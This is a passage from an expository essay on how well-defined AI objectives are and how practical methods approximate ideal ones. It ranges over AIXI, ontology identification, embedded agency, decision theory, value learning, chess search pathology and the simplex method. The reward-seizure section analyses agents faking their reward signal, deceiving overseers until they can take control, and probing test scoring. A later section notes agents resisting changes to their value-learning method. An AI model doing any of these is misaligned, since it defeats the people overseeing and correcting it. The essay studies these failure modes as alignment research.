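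The weights are more controversial. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. On an intelligence test, the expected answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although there is a polynomial that fits those four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so two people who accept the formula may still rank agents differently.

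The score is also hard to turn into a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable.

The ideal solution is Hutter's AIXI. This agent treats programs as hypotheses about its environment and weighs them as Solomonoff induction does. It looks ahead a fixed number of turns, h, and calculates the expected reward of each course of action, taking into account that it can respond to what it sees along the way. It takes the first action of the best course, then repeats the process on the next turn.

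AIXI is uncomputable, and its fixed horizon can make it choose badly. Soares imagines a button that subtracts 1 point when pressed, adds 10 points h turns later and subtracts 100 points on the turn after that. The large loss is always just beyond the horizon, so AIXI keeps pressing the button even after it has learned how the button works. Soares regards this as a minor quibble. He writes that if Legg and Hutter's formula captured the real problem, creating general intelligence would be a matter of approximating AIXI.

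### High scores for seizing the reward

V counts rewards, which the agent receives as part of its perceptions. This is a problem because the agent's score then depends only on the signals that reach it. Soares gives the example of an agent that watches a video feed and gets a reward whenever smiling human faces appear. A high-scoring agent would very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there.

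People could hand out the rewards themselves and penalise the agent whenever they caught it interfering. Soares expects this to work only for a while. Once the agent has learned that people control the reward, its best plan is to keep them happy while it looks for a way to take control. Better sensors would make deception harder, but the agent will pursue the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward, and Soares thinks this is nearly impossible to guarantee. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports related behaviour in existing systems, where agents under test seemed mainly to be investigating how the test scored them.

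Legg and Hutter set out to define intelligence and did not claim that an intelligent agent would do what people want. Taking over a camera may well be a clever way to collect reward, and if so, an agent that does it should get a high score under their formula. Soares's criticism applies to anyone who uses the formula to state the intended problem.

Some problems escape this criticism. In his essay for MIRI, Soares describes an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. Answering well is the only way to get a high score, so a cut-down AIXI with enough computing power would learn to do it. If the box were destructible, the best plan would very likely be to open it and make it always give full marks.

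### Making diamonds with unlimited computing power

The obvious repair is to score what happens in the world instead of what the agent perceives. In the same essay, Soares shows how difficult this is even for a very simple goal. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and some robotic factories and laboratories, that must fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the computer may take anything apart to get the carbon. Soares argues that nobody knows how to write the program, even though computing power is unlimited and the goal involves no human values.

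In his simplified outline, the program builds a model of the world, predicts what would happen under each plan, and ranks the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain.

For the first step, Solomonoff induction can find programs that reproduce everything the computer has observed. But it treats each program as a black box that produces sensory data, and doesn't identify which part, if any, represents a carbon atom. This is a problem for an agent whose goal is diamonds, which has to look inside the model, but not for one whose goal is reward, because the reward is in the output. When Soares wrote the essay, nobody knew how to build models that could be inspected this way, even with unlimited computing power.

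The second step is harder than it seems, even though a computer can run a model forward. AIXI can feed different actions into each program and see what comes out because every program has an input for the agent's actions. But the Jupiter-sized computer is a physical object, so an accurate model of the world would include it and whatever determines which plan it will carry out. Every other plan would then contradict the model, and somebody has to define what the model should predict for those plans.

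The third step requires the program to find the carbon. Suppose its programmers write a routine that searches the model for atoms with six protons. This works as long as the model describes matter in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons. If the computer later switches to a model that treats these particles as disturbances in quantum fields, the new model may contain no list of particles to search. The routine might then find none of the diamonds, even though they still exist, or it might count something else.

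This is the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the set of kinds of things that a model or goal refers to, and the problem is to find what a goal refers to in a model that describes the world in other terms. *Ontology identification*, an Alignment Forum entry, isolates this difficulty by assuming the diamond-maker has unlimited computing power, a processor separate from the rest of the world, and no other agents like itself to deal with.

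Soares expects any detailed and accurate model of a world with diamonds to contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, just as atomic theory contains something that corresponds to water. But the match may be convoluted and full of edge cases. An agent that searches for the highest possible count could easily end up in one of them.

People do cope with such changes. They went on valuing diamonds after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. Soares suggests that we reason outwards from the middle, starting with people and rocks and adding atoms and fields later, without ever being certain that we have reached the lowest level. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that human values refer to high-level things, so they can survive large changes in our picture of the low level. This is some evidence that the problem has a solution, but it doesn't yet give us a procedure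 that anyone could program.

### An agent inside its own environment

In both Solomonoff's and Hutter's problems, the agent is separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant compare this agent to a man playing a video game who can hold every possible game in his mind and never has to think about himself. A real agent is embedded, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, can alter its own parts, and may have no clear boundary.

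Soares illustrates the difference with the Heating Up game. A box contains ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could get all ten by cracking the box open, but this requires an enormous computation, which gives off heat. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes. The result depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does. Legg and Hutter's measure cannot include this game, because their environments respond only to the agent's actions.

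Embedding the agent in its environment reopens the three questions that Solomonoff had answered. Most programs do not contain the agent, so it would be strange to score the agent against all of them, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain a given algorithm. The set of environments must also include the real world, whose physics may differ from what we expect, as it did for Newton's followers. It is also less clear how to score an agent, such as whether it should get credit for building a new sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict. Finally, it is not obvious how to measure simplicity once the set of environments has changed.

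Limiting the ideal agents' computation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a Solomonoff predictor considers only programs that take at most t steps per turn. To run all of them, it must take more than t steps itself, and so must any world that contains it. It therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. An unbounded AIXI has a similar problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside the class of environments that the first one considers.

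An agent can sometimes do well even if the true world is missing from its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI's total prediction error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, whether or not the world is computable. But this guarantee covers only predictions, and the known results about how well AIXI acts assume that the true world is among its hypotheses.

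### Comparing actions that will never happen

The best available action is the one that would lead to the best result. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein ask what this means for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, where the present state fixes everything that happens next. The agent will take only one action, so to call that action the best, we have to say what would have happened if it had taken another. An accurate description of the world doesn't include that event.

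One approach, evidential decision theory, evaluates an action by how likely each outcome is given that the agent takes it. Calculating this requires dividing by the probability of the action, so the result is undefined for any action the agent is certain not to take. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the division is possible, but the result can still be absurd. For example, if the agent would take the better action only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it may associate that action with damage and avoid it.

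Logical proof can go wrong too. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that has to choose between $5 and $10. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it proves the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it takes the $5. The statement is then true, because the agent did not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The agent can prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property is provable, so an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

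The Prisoner's Dilemma raises another difficulty when the two players are identical deterministic programs. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect, without communicating. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, only what an action causes matters. One player's choice has no physical effect on the other's, so the other player's probability of cooperating is taken to be some fixed p. Cooperation is then worth 2p points and defection 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defection looks better whatever p is, so both programs defect and get 1 point each.

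But identical programs must make the same choice, so either both get 2 points or both get 1. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the program should cooperate. Many decision theorists disagree and think it is rational to defect even against an exact copy.

Anyone who sides with Soares and Fallenstein has to define which other parts of the world change when the agent's choice changes. This is easy for an exact copy of the agent. In their research agenda, they ask about the same algorithm written in another programming language, and about a program that behaves the same way only 98% of the time, but they had no general answer.

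People would have to choose a better decision theory before building the agent, even though the agent has good reason to improve its own decisions. Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal reasoner would fix its reasoning only for dilemmas that begin after the fix. Suppose it learns that someone will copy it tomorrow and make it play against the copy. It will rewrite itself today so that it cooperates, because the copy will inherit the change. If it gets the chance only after the copying, it will not rewrite itself, because the change can no longer affect the copy.

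### What later work settled

AIXI cannot consider other agents like itself. Researchers at MIRI solved this problem by giving the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same device. When a question leads to a paradox, the oracle randomises its answer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider this an excellent approach to embedding, partly because a computer can approximate the agent more closely the longer it runs. But the ideal version still has unlimited computing power, and it is not clear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

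Wyeth and Hutter also examined a simpler repair that researchers had usually assumed would fail. Their "joint AIXI" treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. They proved that it can fail to learn a trivial environment in which each perception just repeats the agent's last action. But the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose such actions itself. With a standard adjustment to its probabilities, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are.

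In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical model in which the agent is just a collection of bits inside the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of embedding, but they suspect it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects that it requires people to supply a probability distribution that already expresses their beliefs about the environment, which is one of the things a statement of the problem was supposed to settle.

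Researchers have also made partial progress on decisions. In one model from 2014, agents can read each other's programs and act on what they can prove about each other. Some can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without letting others exploit them. An agent using updateless decision theory considers what would follow if its algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs, so it cooperates with an identical copy. But Soares and Fallenstein found no fully satisfactory way to define what would follow.

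Another result, logical induction, is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that the reasoner has not yet proved or disproved. Demski and Garrabrant call it an early attempt. Their 2019 list of open problems still included how to reason about actions one will not take, how to connect models at different levels of detail, and what to do when a goal refers to things that a better model leaves out. The results that Wyeth and Hutter proved in 2025 concern learning and prediction, so they do not help the diamond-maker identify carbon in its model of the world.

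### Learning the objective from people

Instead of writing the objective down, designers could have the system learn it from people. Soares and Fallenstein partly agree. In their agenda, they call a solution to the value learning problem vital because beneficial behaviour is so hard to specify concretely. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine tries to help a person while working out what that person wants.

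This approach is attractive because nobody has to define diamond, let alone a flourishing life, and because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to listen when they correct it. The approach also seems closer to how people learn to help each other.

Even if a system learns its objective, somebody must still say what counts as learning it correctly. Demski and Garrabrant compare a machine much more intelligent than its users to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to have consistent goals, or its goals may refer to things that do not exist. By asking questions in the right way, the adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. If the machine only has to find an objective that fits its users' answers, it may likewise have many to choose from.

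The makers also have to get the learning method right. Soares and Fallenstein warn that an agent that is uncertain about values and learns them by a fixed method would still have an incentive to resist changes to that method, even if the method was flawed. If a learned objective is about the outside world, the machine still has to find the things the objective refers to in its own model of the world.

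Small errors in the learned objective can become large ones. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they start optimising it. Demski and Garrabrant give the mild example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the chosen players will tend to be worse than their height suggests. Cases where the correlation breaks down altogether at the extremes are more worrying. A learned objective could match what people want in every ordinary case but differ wildly in cases that only a powerful search would reach, and tests on ordinary cases would not reveal this.

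Still, a definition of correct learning requires much less than a complete list of human values. Solomonoff specified the possible environments, their weights and a score without having to write down the laws of physics. An agent that scores well has to learn the regularities of whatever world it is in. A statement of the value learning problem could similarly specify possible objectives, their weights and a score. The hard part would be defining the score. A predictor can check its forecast against the next bit, but a value learner sees only what people say and do. Since people make mistakes and change their minds, the statement would have to define which actions show what they want and which are errors.

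## From a perfect chess program to one that can be run

The rules of chess have defined the problem exactly for centuries, because they fix which moves are legal and what counts as a win. An explanation of why a practical program should solve that problem came much later and still has gaps.

Edgar Allan Poe thought no machine could play chess. In April 1836 he wrote in the Southern Literary Messenger about the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton built by Wolfgang von Kempelen. Its later owner, Johann Mälzel, had just exhibited it in Richmond, Virginia. In a passage that History of Information reprints, Poe compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that a machine can calculate because every step follows from the data, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the one before. Even if the machine's own moves did, the opponent's choices would interrupt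 them. Poe concluded that a mind must be directing the Turk, and he thought he could prove it mathematically.

Poe also pointed out that the Turk sometimes lost. He thought it no harder in principle to build a machine that wins every game than one that wins a single game, so a real machine would always win.

The Turk did have a chess player hidden inside. Poe's proof of this was unsound, and his best evidence came from watching the Turk play. About two seconds before the arm moved, something stirred under the figure's left shoulder. If the opponent took back his move at that moment, the arm stayed still, although Mälzel had not yet touched the Turk's board, so somebody inside had to be following the game.

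In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a counterexample, a device that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gave the general answer. A machine can play without knowing what its opponent will do if it has a rule that picks a move in every position, because the opponent's move just gives the rule a new position. Shannon called Poe's other argument a non sequitur, because it assumes that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that sometimes wins. But Poe was partly right, because the rule for perfect chess is short. The difficulty is how long it would take to follow.

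### Working back from the end of the game

Count a win for White as +1, a draw as 0 and a win for Black as −1. The value v(P) of a position P is then

v(P) = the result, if the game is over at P
v(P) = the largest value among the positions one move away, if it is White's turn
v(P) = the smallest value among the positions one move away, if it is Black's turn

This recursion, called minimax, always reaches a result because a game of chess cannot go on forever. Shannon put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves, under the rule that a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

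Kaindl's *Minimaxing* illustrates the recursion with a small tree. White moves, Black replies and White moves again, with two choices each time. The numbers in the tree are points for White.

| White's first move | Black's reply | Endings White can choose between | White's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3, −2 | +3 |
| A | A2 | +4, +9 | +9 |
| B | B1 | −2, −1 | −1 |
| B | B2 | +4, −5 | +4 |

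Black wants the total low, so Black answers A with A1, leaving White with 3, and B with B1, leaving White with −1. White should play A, and the game is worth 3 points to White.

The same procedure would play perfect chess. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 moves by each side then has about 10^120 variations. He wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10^106 years. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but it would need about 10^43 entries.

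### What unlimited computing power teaches and hides

Shannon's procedure is an unbounded solution, meaning it would solve the problem given unlimited computing power. Unbounded analysis is the study of such solutions. AIXI is the corresponding unbounded solution for agents that seek reward.

Soares's essay for MIRI explains why anyone would want a program that nobody can run. It divides the open problems of AI into those that people could solve with a big enough computer and those that they could not solve even then. Someone who cannot say how to write the program for an arbitrarily large computer is probably missing a concept, as Poe was missing the game tree. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, searched only part of the game tree. The essay adds that the founders of DeepMind named Shane Legg's thesis, which described in principle how to solve any reward-seeking problem,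 as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. It is hard to tell how much that theory contributed to what DeepMind later built.

Because the recursion defines the right answer in every position, people can also ask how often a practical program finds it. In a few endgames with very few pieces, they can run the perfect procedure and compare its answers with the program's.

Soares and Fallenstein go further and think it would be hard to show that a chess heuristic deserves trust without first understanding game trees and how to search them. The history supports this only in part. Players knew long before 1950 that a queen is worth about nine pawns and that rooks belong on open files. Shannon describes such principles as generalisations from many games that are only statistically valid and probably each have a counterexample. Players had good grounds to rely on them most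 of the time. The game tree explained what these principles estimate, which is the result of a calculation that nobody can finish.

An unbounded solution also leaves things out, most obviously the time and computation that thinking takes. Shannon imagined a game between two players of unlimited intellect, Mr. A and Mr. B. They sit down, draw for colours and look at the board for a moment. Then one of them resigns, or one offers a draw and the other accepts.

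For perfect players, all won positions are equally good. Ordinary players make mistakes, so they would much rather be a queen ahead than a pawn ahead. The value v(P) cannot express this preference. It also cannot distinguish between ten moves that all lead to a theoretical draw, even if one of them sets a trap that most opponents would fall into. So v(P) fully describes perfect chess but omits some of what people want from a program that has three minutes to beat a fallible opponent.

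Assuming unlimited computing power also leaves out a kind of uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a very complicated machine, with one chute where a ball goes in and two where it might come out. Someone may know every part of the machine and still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. They call this logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory can't represent it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. A chess program contains all the rules, and the rules determine whether White can force a win from the start, but the program has to choose a move without knowing the answer. Soares and Fallenstein think almost all practical reasoning involves this kind of uncertainty.

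### Skipping branches without changing the answer

Alpha–beta search is one step from the ideal program towards a usable one. It returns exactly the value that the full minimax recursion would, but usually examines far fewer positions.

In Kaindl's tree, suppose the program has worked out that A1 gives White 3 points. It turns to A2 and finds an ending worth +4. White would get at least 4 after A2, so Black will prefer A1, and the program can skip the +9 ending. A is therefore worth 3. Next the program looks at B1 and finds that White gets −1 there. Black can hold White to −1 or less after B, and White can get 3 from A, so the program can skip B2. It has looked at five of the eight endings.

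The general method keeps two numbers. Alpha is the best result White can already be sure of from the moves examined so far, and beta is the lowest result to which Black can already hold White. The proof that skipping is safe works backwards from the endings. It shows that the number the program returns for a position is always one of the following:

- the exact value of the position
- a number at or above beta, with the true value at least as high
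- a number at or below alpha, with the true value at least as low

If the game is over, the program returns the exact value. Suppose the claim holds for every position one move further on, and that it is White's turn. If some move returns a number at or above beta, that move's true value is at least that number, so White's best move is worth at least as much and the program can stop. If no move does, the program has examined them all, and the largest number it found is either the exact value or an upper bound at or below alpha. The argument for Black's turn is symmetric. The search starts with alpha at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity, so the program must return the exact value.

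This proof does not depend on any facts about chess or on the order in which the program examines moves. It holds for every finite tree, including trees that nobody will ever test.

*Research Re* (2024) accounts for the saving in terms of bounds. To show that White can get at least 3 points in the small tree, one needs a single good move for White at each turn and all of Black's replies. That takes the endings +3 and +4. To show that White can get no more than 3, one needs a single reply for Black and all of White's moves, which takes +3, −2, −2 and −1. The +3 appears in both lists, so five endings are enough. With b moves at each turn and a search d moves deep, the smallest possible number of endings is

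b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For 30 moves and a depth of six (three by each side), this is 53,999 instead of 729 million. The program gets the full saving only if it tries the best moves first, and with the worst ordering it saves nothing. Even a perfect ordering would only cut Shannon's 10^120 variations to roughly 10^60.

Some games need no search. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and the one who takes the last match wins. A player can tell who will win by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. This rule always gives the same result as searching the full game tree. Shannon thought chess probably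 had no such shortcut, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

### Stopping before the end

A chess program that people can run therefore has to stop looking at some point and guess. Shannon proposed an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position from what is on the board. In simplified form it is

f = 9(queens) + 5(rooks) + 3(bishops and knights) + (pawns) − 0.5(weak pawns) + 0.1(legal moves)

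where each bracket holds White's number minus Black's. If White is a bishop ahead, two pawns behind, and has five more legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. He called the last two weights his own rough estimates. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works back with the minimax recursion as if the scores were true.

Shannon saw two problems with this. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, and evaluating them would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a million positions a second. The program might also stop in the middle of an exchange, after White has captured a queen and before Black recaptures, and count White as a queen ahead. He suggested following captures and checks until the position settled down, and ignoring pointless moves. In one experiment he cites, a chess master chose a move after considering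 only 44 positions.

Alpha–beta works on this shortened tree too, and the proof still holds. But the proof now shows only that the program returns the minimax value of the guesses. It gives no reason to think that this value is close to v(P).

A simple argument does connect them. If the guesses are on the same scale as v, from −1 to +1, and every guess is within ε of the truth, then the value at the top of the tree is also within ε of the truth. This is because raising or lowering all the scores in a tree by ε shifts every maximum and minimum by exactly ε. The move the program picks is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one.

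The bound is correct but useless for chess, because nobody knows a small ε that works. If the function scores even one lost position as a certain win, ε is 2, the full width of the scale. Kaindl notes there was no satisfactory theory of what the scores mean, and no measure of how reliable any one of them is. To say more, we have to ask how often the function is wrong.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

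Suppose a player has two possible moves, and a program judges whether each resulting position is won or lost for that player. Each judgment has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The current position is won if either move leads to a won position, so the program reports a win if it judges either resulting position to be won.

- If both moves really lose, the report is wrong when the program misjudges at least one of them, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.
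- If exactly one move wins, the report is wrong when the program misjudges the winning move and correctly judges the losing one, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time.
- If both moves win, the program has to misjudge both, which happens 0.1² = 1% of the time.

If the program had scored the original position directly, it would have been wrong 10% of the time. Looking one move ahead nearly doubles that error rate when both moves lose and cuts it to a tenth when both win.

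The effect over several moves depends on how often each case comes up. Take a tree in which a player with a won position always has one winning move and one losing move. (In a lost position, every move loses by definition.) Let w be the program's error rate on positions that are won for the player to move, and l its error rate on positions that are lost. Looking one move further changes these rates to

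w′ = l(1 − w)
l′ = 1 − (1 − w)²

Both error rates start at 10%. After one step they are 9% and 19%, and after three they are about 14% and 32%. A player in a won position chooses between one position of each kind. If the program breaks ties at random, it finds the winning move with probability 1 − (w + l)/2, where w and l are its error rates on those two positions.

| Moves ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
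|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right move | 90% | 86% | 83% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 64% | 59% |

A coin toss would give 50%, so all the extra computation is steadily turning a good program into a random one.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that this happens on an infinite class of trees that includes the one above. For almost every evaluation function with independent errors, and for all but finitely many combinations of winning and losing moves, the program's chance of choosing correctly falls towards that of a random choice as the search gets deeper. All the moves become more and more likely to receive the same score, in which case the program has to pick one at random. This continues until the search reaches the end of the game, where the true results are available.

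The researcher Daniel Dewey has doubted that the good properties of ideal agents survive approximation. Game-tree pathology is a small, exact case in which one of them does not. Minimax makes perfect decisions when its scores are exact, but when they are only nearly correct, searching with minimax can lead to worse decisions than choosing moves by those scores directly.

### Why chess mostly escapes

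Chess programs do not behave like this. Kaindl reports that Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program BELLE against one another, with versions looking from three to eight moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately). The eight-move version beat the seven-move version by 16½ to 3½. Each additional move of lookahead added about 250 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, and a player with that advantage can expect to score about 81% of the available points.

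The most widely accepted explanation is that neighbouring positions resemble each other. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared two families of artificial games with identical moves. Players take turns cutting a board into strips and keeping one strip, until a single square decides the winner. In P-games, each square is a win or a loss at random. In N-games, every move adds or subtracts a point, and the total decides the square, so positions that share most of their history tend to be similarly strong. These are his results for games seven moves from the end with five choices per move, based on 3,200 games of each kind:

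| Moves ahead | Correct choices in P-games | Correct choices in N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |

With only two choices per move, P-games of this length did not show the problem either.

Chess is much more like an N-game, since a move changes only a small part of the board. Kaindl calls it absurd to think that if one player has twice as many pieces as the other, the positions that follow will be won or lost at random. Many positions in a search are so one-sided that a single bad move cannot change the result, as in the favourable case of the 10% example, where both moves win. Don Beal checked this in the ending of king and pawn against king, which has a complete table of results, and found that won and lost positions cluster enough for looking ahead to help.

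Judea Pearl gave another explanation. When a line of play ends early, the search can score it without error, and he showed that scattering such endings through a pathological tree removes the pathology. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, found the same thing in an experiment. A program that detected wins only at the bottom of the tree behaved pathologically, but one that detected them at various levels did not. Kaindl doubts that this explains much about chess. In one tournament program, the game was over in usually fewer than 0.1% of the positions searched, and looking ahead is useful even when the search reaches no such positions.

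Programs already played strong chess when *Minimaxing* appeared in 1988, but the paper still calls minimax's success "a theoretical mystery". Pearl and Kaindl disagreed about what the artificial games had shown. Pearl thought minimax magnifies errors in chess too, but that something else hides the damage. Kaindl thought the damage came from an assumption of independence that is false in chess. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) mentions a third possibility, that modelling the errors more realistically may be enough to remove the problem.

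Later experiments in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found that looking ahead can still lead to worse moves in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. This problem is worst when there are many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differ a lot, and when the evaluation function can give only a few different scores.

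Newer programs such as AlphaGo and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position to the tree at a time, mostly along promising lines, and scores each move by the average of the results below it. Its best-known version, UCT, has been proven to find the best move in the limit. But the time this takes can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree, so this guarantee may be of little use for a search of realistic length. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that more search can make UCT play worse too. The paper proves this for games in which every move but one loses a won position, even if the evaluation function is perfect. The proof requires a very large setting for how much the program explores (about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, where values near 1 are common), but the paper's experiments found the effect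 in a range of artificial games.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also measured how unforgiving real chess is. In 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was winning. This seems to contradict Kaindl's picture of one-sided positions that are hard to spoil, but the figure probably exaggerates the danger. They ignored draws and took the sign of a strong chess program's score as the truth, so a slip from slightly better to slightly worse counted as a change of winner. They also found that late in the game most positions are either very forgiving or very unforgiving, so both descriptions may be right about different parts of chess.

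### The simplex method

A method can also work for decades before anyone explains why. Linear programming finds the quantities that make a total as large as possible within certain limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its materials. Each limit is a flat boundary, and together they enclose a solid with many corners. If there is a best solution, there is one at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better.

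The shape of the solid guarantees that a corner with no better neighbour is the best of all, so the method gives the right answer when it stops. It was a heuristic only in its running time, because nobody could prove that it would stop soon. In practice the number of steps was usually a small multiple of the number of limits.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published problems on which it is terribly slow. In a version common in textbooks, the task is to maximise 100x + 10y + z, where none of the three can be negative and

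x ≤ 1
20x + y ≤ 100
200x + 20y + z ≤ 10,000

Dantzig's usual rule is to raise whichever quantity increases the total fastest per unit. Starting from zero, the method produces totals of 0, 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100, 9,900 and 10,000. It visits all eight corners, although it could have gone straight from the first to the last by raising z. With n quantities it takes 2^n − 1 steps. For 50 quantities, a computer doing a million steps a second would need about 36 years.

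People kept using the simplex method because their problems did not behave like that. Around 1980, Karl Heinz Borgwardt and Stephen Smale showed that variants of it are fast on average when the numbers in the problem are random. This was progress, but the numbers in a factory's problem are not random.

In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a better way to describe real problems. They let an adversary choose any problem, then add a small random error of size σ to its numbers. The method's smoothed complexity is the average number of steps it takes over those errors, for the worst problem the adversary can choose. They proved that this grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ. This means the very slow cases are isolated, and a small change to the numbers almost always produces a faster one. Since figures such as prices and quantities contain small errors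 anyway, a real problem is unlikely to be one of the slow cases.

The explanation came 54 years after the method and is incomplete. Spielman and Teng's original bound is a polynomial whose degree is too high to predict actual running times, and it applies to a variant of the method that commercial software does not normally use. Many real problems also contain exact zeros and ones that measurement error would not disturb. Still, the analysis explains how the method can have very slow worst cases that its users rarely encounter.

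### Four answers to "why should this work?"

These examples give four kinds of answer, which differ in what they rule out.

| Kind of answer | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of equivalence: the practical method always gives the same result as the ideal one | Alpha–beta search; the binary rule for Nim | Whether the ideal method was working on the right problem, or from the right scores |
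| Error bound: the result is within a stated distance of the ideal | Minimax on scores that are all within ε of the truth; UCT's guarantee in the limit | Whether ε is small, or whether the search is long enough |
| Explanation from typical cases: the method works on cases with a certain feature, which real cases usually have | The simplex method since Spielman and Teng; similar neighbouring positions in chess | Cases without that feature |
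| Track record alone: the method has worked so far | The simplex method in its early decades; Shannon's piece values | Any case that differs from the earlier ones, in ways nobody can specify |

One program can rest on several kinds of justification. A classical chess program has a proof for its alpha–beta search, a partial explanation for why looking ahead helps, and mostly a track record for its evaluation function. The proof is the strongest of these, but it does not support the scores that the evaluation function assigns.

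Soares and Fallenstein ask for a precise understanding of why a practical system should solve the intended problem, but do not say what kind of answer would be enough. A track record alone clearly would not be enough. Equivalence is too much to expect of most heuristics, as Shannon's numbers show for chess. For a smarter-than-human system, the realistic hope is probably an error bound or an explanation from typical cases.

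Industry relied on the simplex method for decades because of its track record, and later theory mostly confirmed what users already believed. This makes it a good example for people who think theory can wait. But a failure only meant a long wait, after which the user could stop the program and try another method. The user could also verify the answer without trusting the method, because a short calculation can prove that a solution to a linear program is optimal. Nobody has a comparable check for the plans of a smarter-than-human system.

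An explanation based on typical cases also needs a reason to expect that the cases will stay typical. For linear programs, measurement error provides that reason, as long as nobody chooses the numbers to the last digit. KataGo had no such protection when an opponent searched for positions that ordinary games rarely reach. A system that searches for unusual plans could reach atypical cases in the same way, even without an opponent.

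## What a proof about a program establishes

The proof that alpha–beta search returns the minimax value covers every finite game tree, including trees no one has searched. Formal verification aims for the same coverage in ordinary software by proving mathematically that a model of a program meets its specification.

Suppose a small program returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. To verify it, someone first has to model it mathematically, here as a function f on the integers with f(x) = −x when x < 0 and f(x) = x when x ≥ 0. The specification might be that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x. If x is negative, then −x is positive, and if x is not negative, f returns it unchanged. This proves that the model of the program meets the specification on infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could show.

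The program can still be wrong in two ways. First, the specification may be too weak. A program that always returns 0 would also meet this one, although the programmer presumably wanted the absolute value of x. Also requiring f(x) to be either x or −x rules that program out.

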